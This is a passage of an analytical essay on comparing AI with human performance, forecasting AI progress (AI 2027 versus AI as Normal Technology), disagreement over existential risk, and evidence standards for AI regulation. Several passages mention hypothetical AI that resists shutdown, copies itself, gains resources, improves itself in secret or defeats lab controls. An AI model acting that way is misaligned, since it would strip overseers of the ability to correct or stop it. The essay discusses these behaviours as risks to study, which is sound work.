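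If Buckner is right, these justifications are weak evidence about how either group reached its ratings, because people often give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. It is more telling that people often withheld a firm judgement when the evidence was thin or conflicting, whereas the models tended to give a confident one. This is a difference in behaviour, and it could mislead users. It also gives a definite prediction about newer models that researchers can test.

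In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what a system would have to do before they stopped calling its behaviour mimicry. Their answer must be measurable, and it must be a standard they would also accept for a person or an animal. This is a good way to detect when sceptics change their standard after a system meets it. It would be fairer to ask the same of Chen's side, since someone who excuses each failure as a human sort of error has also stopped responding to evidence.

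The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the bigger problem is the question itself. That seems right, because Story and Chen could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent. Testing can answer narrower questions, such as whether a model can read a chart as reliably as an accountant.

### Comparisons that flatter AI

Most of the mismatches described so far make AI look worse than it is, but others make it look better. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises that whenever readers hear that AI has outperformed people, they should look closely at the people it was compared with. One of his examples is a 2023 study of 195 medical questions from Reddit. Assessors rated 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, but only 22 percent of the doctors' answers. The doctors' answers were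 posts on a public forum, which are a poor guide to what doctors tell patients in a consultation.

The choice of people can matter even when everyone takes the same exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez later showed that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. Compared only with people who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

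An employer can also infer less from a model's exam score than from a person's. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years in law school and can probably also interview a client, notice a missing document and remember what happened last week. We know from experience that these abilities tend to go together in people, but a model that passes the exam may lack the others.

It is also unfair to compare a model's best attempt with a person's only attempt. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving problems of some kind on each attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts and researchers count the best, it will succeed 97 percent of the time. A person who solves 60 percent of the problems at the first attempt will look much worse, although she is twice as reliable. Counting the best attempt makes sense only if someone can easily tell which of the ten is right, as with a proof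 that a computer can check.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 86 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

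Random errors can help explain the fall. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time, and so would a person with the same error rate. The lower figure is still the one that matters to someone who relies on a model all day.

The test is also biased in the other direction. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to get them wrong. This is a sensible way to look for a model's weaknesses, but it can't show whether people or models are more reliable overall. A test of long multiplication would make people look just as unreliable.

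### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Tests of whole pieces of work avoid some of the problems with exams. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) on real projects that freelancers were paid to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

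Someone who quoted the first figure in November 2026 as a measure of what AI could do would have understated it by a factor of more than 16, though the figure was correct when Mazeika's team published it. Even a current figure should be quoted with the name of the model, because recent models differ. Anthropic's announcement put two others, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent. The best model, at 41.3 percent, still fell short of the professional on most projects.

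Failures go out of date faster than successes. If a model solved a problem in 2025, AI can solve that problem, whatever later models do, but if every model failed, we know only that those models failed under those conditions. The results in *The Illusion of Thinking* come from models available by early 2025, and the image networks that couldn't tell whether two shapes were the same are older still. Neither result is evidence about the models of late 2026 unless someone repeats the test.

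The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus is also partly out of date. They played down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems as isolated cases, some of them obscure, solved by recombining known techniques. By November, Kelly and colleagues could point to AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and to a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Neither problem is obscure, but the three critics' argument that success at some tasks doesn't establish general intelligence is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how hard the tasks are.

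### What a fair test should report

Results go out of date quickly, so a report should give the exact model, the date of the test and the settings. A claim like "AI can't do this" is too vague to check a year later. The settings matter because a reasoning model may fail a problem when it can write only a little working but solve it when it can write more.

The report should print the instructions each side received, including any examples, practice or feedback. Lampinen could find the flaw in the earlier comparison only because he could see that the people had received training. The report should also list the tools, time limit and number of attempts each side was allowed. Equal conditions aren't always fair, because, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, a program can repeat a task many times without tiring, but people may need shorter sessions to show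 what they can do.

Readers also need to know who the people were. *StateSight* (2026), a test of whether models can work out the arrangement of objects from pictures, describes its human group well. Thirty adults answered the same 60 questions on laptops, with no time limit. They could zoom in on the pictures but could not use calculators, the internet, AI systems, drawings or one another's help. The researchers marked people and models by the same rules. They also warned that they had recruited whoever was available, so the results don't show how well people in general would score.

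The ban on participants using AI systems is becoming more important, since people who take part online could paste the questions into a chatbot. Researchers would then be comparing one model's answers with another's while believing that the second set came from people.

The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers who want to know whether a model can replace a tax adviser should compare it with tax advisers who have their usual software and a normal working day. If they want to know whether it reasons as people do, they might do better to compare it with ordinary adults who have the same instructions as the model and no software. A model could easily beat the second group and lose to the first, so describing it only as "human-level" leaves out which people it was compared with.

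## Comparing rival views of where AI is heading

Many disputes about AI concern what it will do to the world over the next few decades. Two accounts from April 2025 have become the best-known rivals. According to one, AI systems will soon take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. According to the other, AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. A well-designed test can show what an AI model does today, but nobody can run an experiment to choose between these accounts, so people usually judge them by their reasoning and by how their short-term predictions have turned out.

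### A story and a framework

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. In January 2027, a newer model triples the normal pace. By the end of that year, AI is better than people at everything. The story has two endings. The race to build more powerful AI continues in one and slows down in the other.

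The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If AI tripled the progress from algorithms and the progress from computing power stayed the same, overall progress would only double. They also expect the speedup to hit limits. If human researchers would run out of improvements in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would run out in 18 to 37 days. A lot depends on how much AI can improve before then.

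The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use it, and argue that each step can only go so fast. For example, a better language model doesn't change who is liable when a hospital makes a mistake. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it.

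The two accounts conflict most clearly over what would happen if AI automated AI research. In *AI 2027* this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the AI systems, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

### How readers misunderstand them

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely, or modal, year for superintelligence to arrive. Many people mistake this for confidence that it would arrive then, but the most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, 8 percent to 2030 and smaller chances to later years. The modal year is 2027, but the median, the first year by which the event is at least 50 percent likely to have happened, is 2030.

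Scott Alexander, a co-author, made this fairly clear at the time in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He asked whether the team expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He explained that they had kept 2027 because Daniel Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying.

Newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared his old mode, 2027, with his new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, and starting from 2027 made the delay look a year longer. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.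 The title *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion.

Readers of the other account often take "normal" to mean "minor". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and that powerful technologies usually have social effects nobody predicted. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Some readers apparently came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. A critic who shows that AI is not a passing fad has therefore refuted a weak man, a view that some people hold but Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

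The accounts also differ in how easily they could turn out to be wrong. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, there is only an 11 percent chance that all ten come true. One wrong detail in *AI 2027* is therefore little evidence against its main claim. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the world of 2027 to be much like that of 2025, and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Such a forecast is hard to get wrong, so they deserve less credit if it comes true. They take more of a risk when they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

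### Eleven points of agreement

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points on which all five agree. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a workshop that July, he, Larsen and Kapoor had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

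They agree that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that businesses will adopt AI gradually, that people can mostly move to tasks it can't do, and that it won't work on its own for long periods. Economic evidence has supported this so far. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that neither output nor employment had shown large effects by October 2026.

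The expectation about working alone is more doubtful. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Most forecasters expected this figure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The joint article doesn't define "long period", so we can't tell whether three hours counts against it.

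The second point is that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because they think developers can't build it in a laboratory and will have to learn slowly from real-world use. They accept that if it did arrive by then, their view would have failed or stopped being useful, which makes this a clear test. The other three think it will more likely than not arrive in that time. Suppose they give it a 60 percent chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5 percent. Its arrival would then favour the other three's view by 12 to 1, while its absence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's by only 2.4 to 1.

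All five also thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Scores are moving in that direction. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. The five disagree about how well benchmark scores reflect usefulness in real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The others also see a gap between scores and usefulness, but think it is smaller.

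The fourth point is that AI may still fail at simple tasks at the end of 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and that strong AGI will probably not exist before that year. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* only just agreed, since their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. The five also wrote that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". Results in mathematics have already put this in serious doubt. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The five could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problems, but their prediction would then rule out much less than it seemed to.

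They also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could eventually automate most mental work, just as machines took over most physical work. The others expect AI that is more important than any earlier technology to arrive very soon.

The remaining points are mostly about what to do. Because nobody has worked out how to make AI systems reliably share our values and aims, the five think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give any of today's systems control of weapons or government decisions. They want developers to be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they want governments to gain technical expertise. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but that it would be dangerous if a company's AI improved itself rapidly in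 secret.

They still disagree about whether people could control a very capable system that didn't share their aims. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say this doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail as systems become superhuman. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against current AI agents. That is some evidence that control is difficult, though it may also reflect how little the companies have spent on it so far.

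There is less evidence about whether AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. In the same update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. A METR study had found a speedup of 4 to 20 percent, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speedup, which is probably too high. Both views are compatible with any speedup from 4 percent to fourfold.

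The comparison also has to keep up with changes in the views. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as an example. Rapid self-improvement would count less against this more cautious claim than against the earlier one. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

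### Looking for a middle position

Readers who find both accounts too extreme often look for a middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard to find, because each account is a coherent explanation of how technology changes society. Someone who combines parts of both may end up with contradictory views. For the same reason, they say that if their own account is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

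They also object to being placed at the sceptical end of the range. Their expectations about jobs are more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject, so they suggest their view may already be the middle position.

The two sides also have difficulty finding out what they disagree about. Alexander's long reply centred on self-improving AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned because they don't think it would remove the obstacles that matter. He also argued that evolution hadn't made people the best possible forecasters. They replied that they had never thought biology set the limit, since people forecast with data, training and computers, including AI.

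They are right that we can't simply average two explanations. But we can divide our confidence between them, as in the earlier calculation with three versions of a theory. Someone can give *AI 2027* a 30 percent chance, *AI as Normal Technology* 50 percent and something else 20 percent without contradicting herself. She would prepare for both futures without expecting a compromise between them.

Some intermediate theories are coherent too. A reader commenting on the joint article asked what would happen if AI did 60 to 70 percent of AI research while people remained essential for new ideas. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 30 percent at their usual speed, research would go about 3.3 times as fast, with no further speedup. That is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect, but it isn't an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their arguments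 about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept their economic arguments while doubting those about safety.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI by bringing the two sides together. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) thought AI far less likely to wipe out humanity than AI experts did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the adversarial collaboration that followed in April and May 2023. A journal article on the collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

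The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

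The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
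| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. The small change was partly a response to outside events, not just to the other side's arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

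Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

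Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general assumptions about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said they would be more impressed by a demonstration of dangerous behaviour.

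The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and most of them probably knew the main arguments already, so we shouldn't conclude that either side was being stubborn. The two sides in the Cogitate study of consciousness could wait for new data, but here the events in dispute lay years ahead. A more worrying result is that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether a person's peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to respond to new evidence, but they can't rule out conformity.

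### Scoring the forecasts

Several of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various people, including himself, had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since the advances they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

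| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
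| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (AI researchers, in 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

These errors aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Underestimating the trend would make many forecasts too low at once, so several misses are weaker evidence of bad judgement than they seem.

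The result also depends on which forecasts we choose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which the median forecasts were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the outcome was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the outcome was 72.6. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low.

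Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. Its forecasters estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the story. They say they were wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, and their biggest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI.

When forecasters grade their own predictions, the result sometimes depends on which version of the forecast they use. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that AI's ability to do long programming tasks had advanced at 1.04 times the pace the project's model predicted. But the graph the project had originally published contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. Readers need both figures because the first is a better test of the model, while the second is a better test of what the project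 told people at the time.

### From short-term forecasts to long-run risk

The good record of *AI 2027* is strong evidence against anyone who expected AI progress to stall in 2025 or 2026. It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that AI may improve rapidly without transforming the economy. Suppose the progress of the past 18 months had a 50 percent chance under their view and a 75 percent chance under *AI 2027*. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. The lack of large effects on jobs and output doesn't favour either account much, since *AI 2027* also predicted gradual adoption at this stage.

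The story's most important claims also come later. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less certain after 2026. Until then, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and someone can be good at extending trends without knowing when they will change.

An essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, describing the years to 2026, gives another reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about the effects on society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that skill at forecasting what AI can do doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting its effects.

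A better estimate of AI's abilities would do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study already thought that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. A sceptic who went from 90 percent confidence in this to certainty, and changed no other belief, would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.12 percent to only 0.13 percent. Faster progress could raise it further by leaving society less time to prepare. But to get near 20 percent, she would have to change her mind about whether AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people could stop it.

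### How much evidence to require before acting

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone settles where AI is heading. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. Casper and his colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They do value evidence, and want the first AI rules to help people find and study the risks.

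In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should be informed by evidence and should also help to produce it, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for faults. It would be a straw man to say that they want governments to wait for proof of harm. The two papers therefore recommend similar first steps. They differ mainly in which mistake they present as the greater concern: neglecting a risk because the evidence is immature, or adopting rules that have little evidence behind them.

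The right standard depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous abilities costs 0.05 units and prevents a tenth of the risk, while strict limits on developing AI cost 50 units and prevent half of it. The reporting rule is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05 percent, and the limits only if it is above 10 percent. The median sceptic, who puts the chance at 0.12 percent, should therefore support the reporting rule and oppose the limits, while the median worried expert, who puts it at 20 percent, should support both.

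This may be why the two sides could agree on openness and audits in their joint article. They have not agreed on stronger measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic ones would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That claim needs evidence too. Requiring thorough proof that AI is dangerous, but none that a restriction would do harm, is an isolated demand for rigor. So is requiring companies to prove that a model is safe without asking whether the restriction would work.

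Nobody can have mature evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, but governments can get evidence about the steps that might lead to one. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Rules requiring tests for such abilities would therefore provide the kind of evidence sceptics want, and if years of good tests found nothing, the concerned experts would have reason to worry less.

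### Real regulators and real companies

Both sides can also fall into what Demsetz called the nirvana approach. Someone may notice that competing companies have reasons to hurry and to keep dangerous results secret, and conclude that officials should decide which models to release. But those officials may know less about AI than the companies do. The joint article calls on governments to build up their expertise, so a plan that relies on well-informed officials assumes an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. *AI 2027* doesn't idealise governments. In Alexander's summary, even if people succeed in aligning AI, power ends up by default with a small group of technology magnates and American officials.

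The opposite mistake is to compare regulation at its worst with a market in which customers punish unsafe companies. Customers can't see what happens inside a laboratory, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal should get the same scrutiny. They want society to rely on resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to unforeseen harms. But they also cite American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how slowly institutions change. Institutions this slow to adopt useful technology may also be too slow to respond when technology does damage.

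A fair comparison of a reporting law with voluntary reporting would look at how each would work in practice. Companies might respond to the law with vague reports that an understaffed agency had no time to read, and if reporting were voluntary, they might publish only what suited them. A government could try the law for two years and then compare it with voluntary reporting by how many serious incidents became known, how soon, and at what cost.
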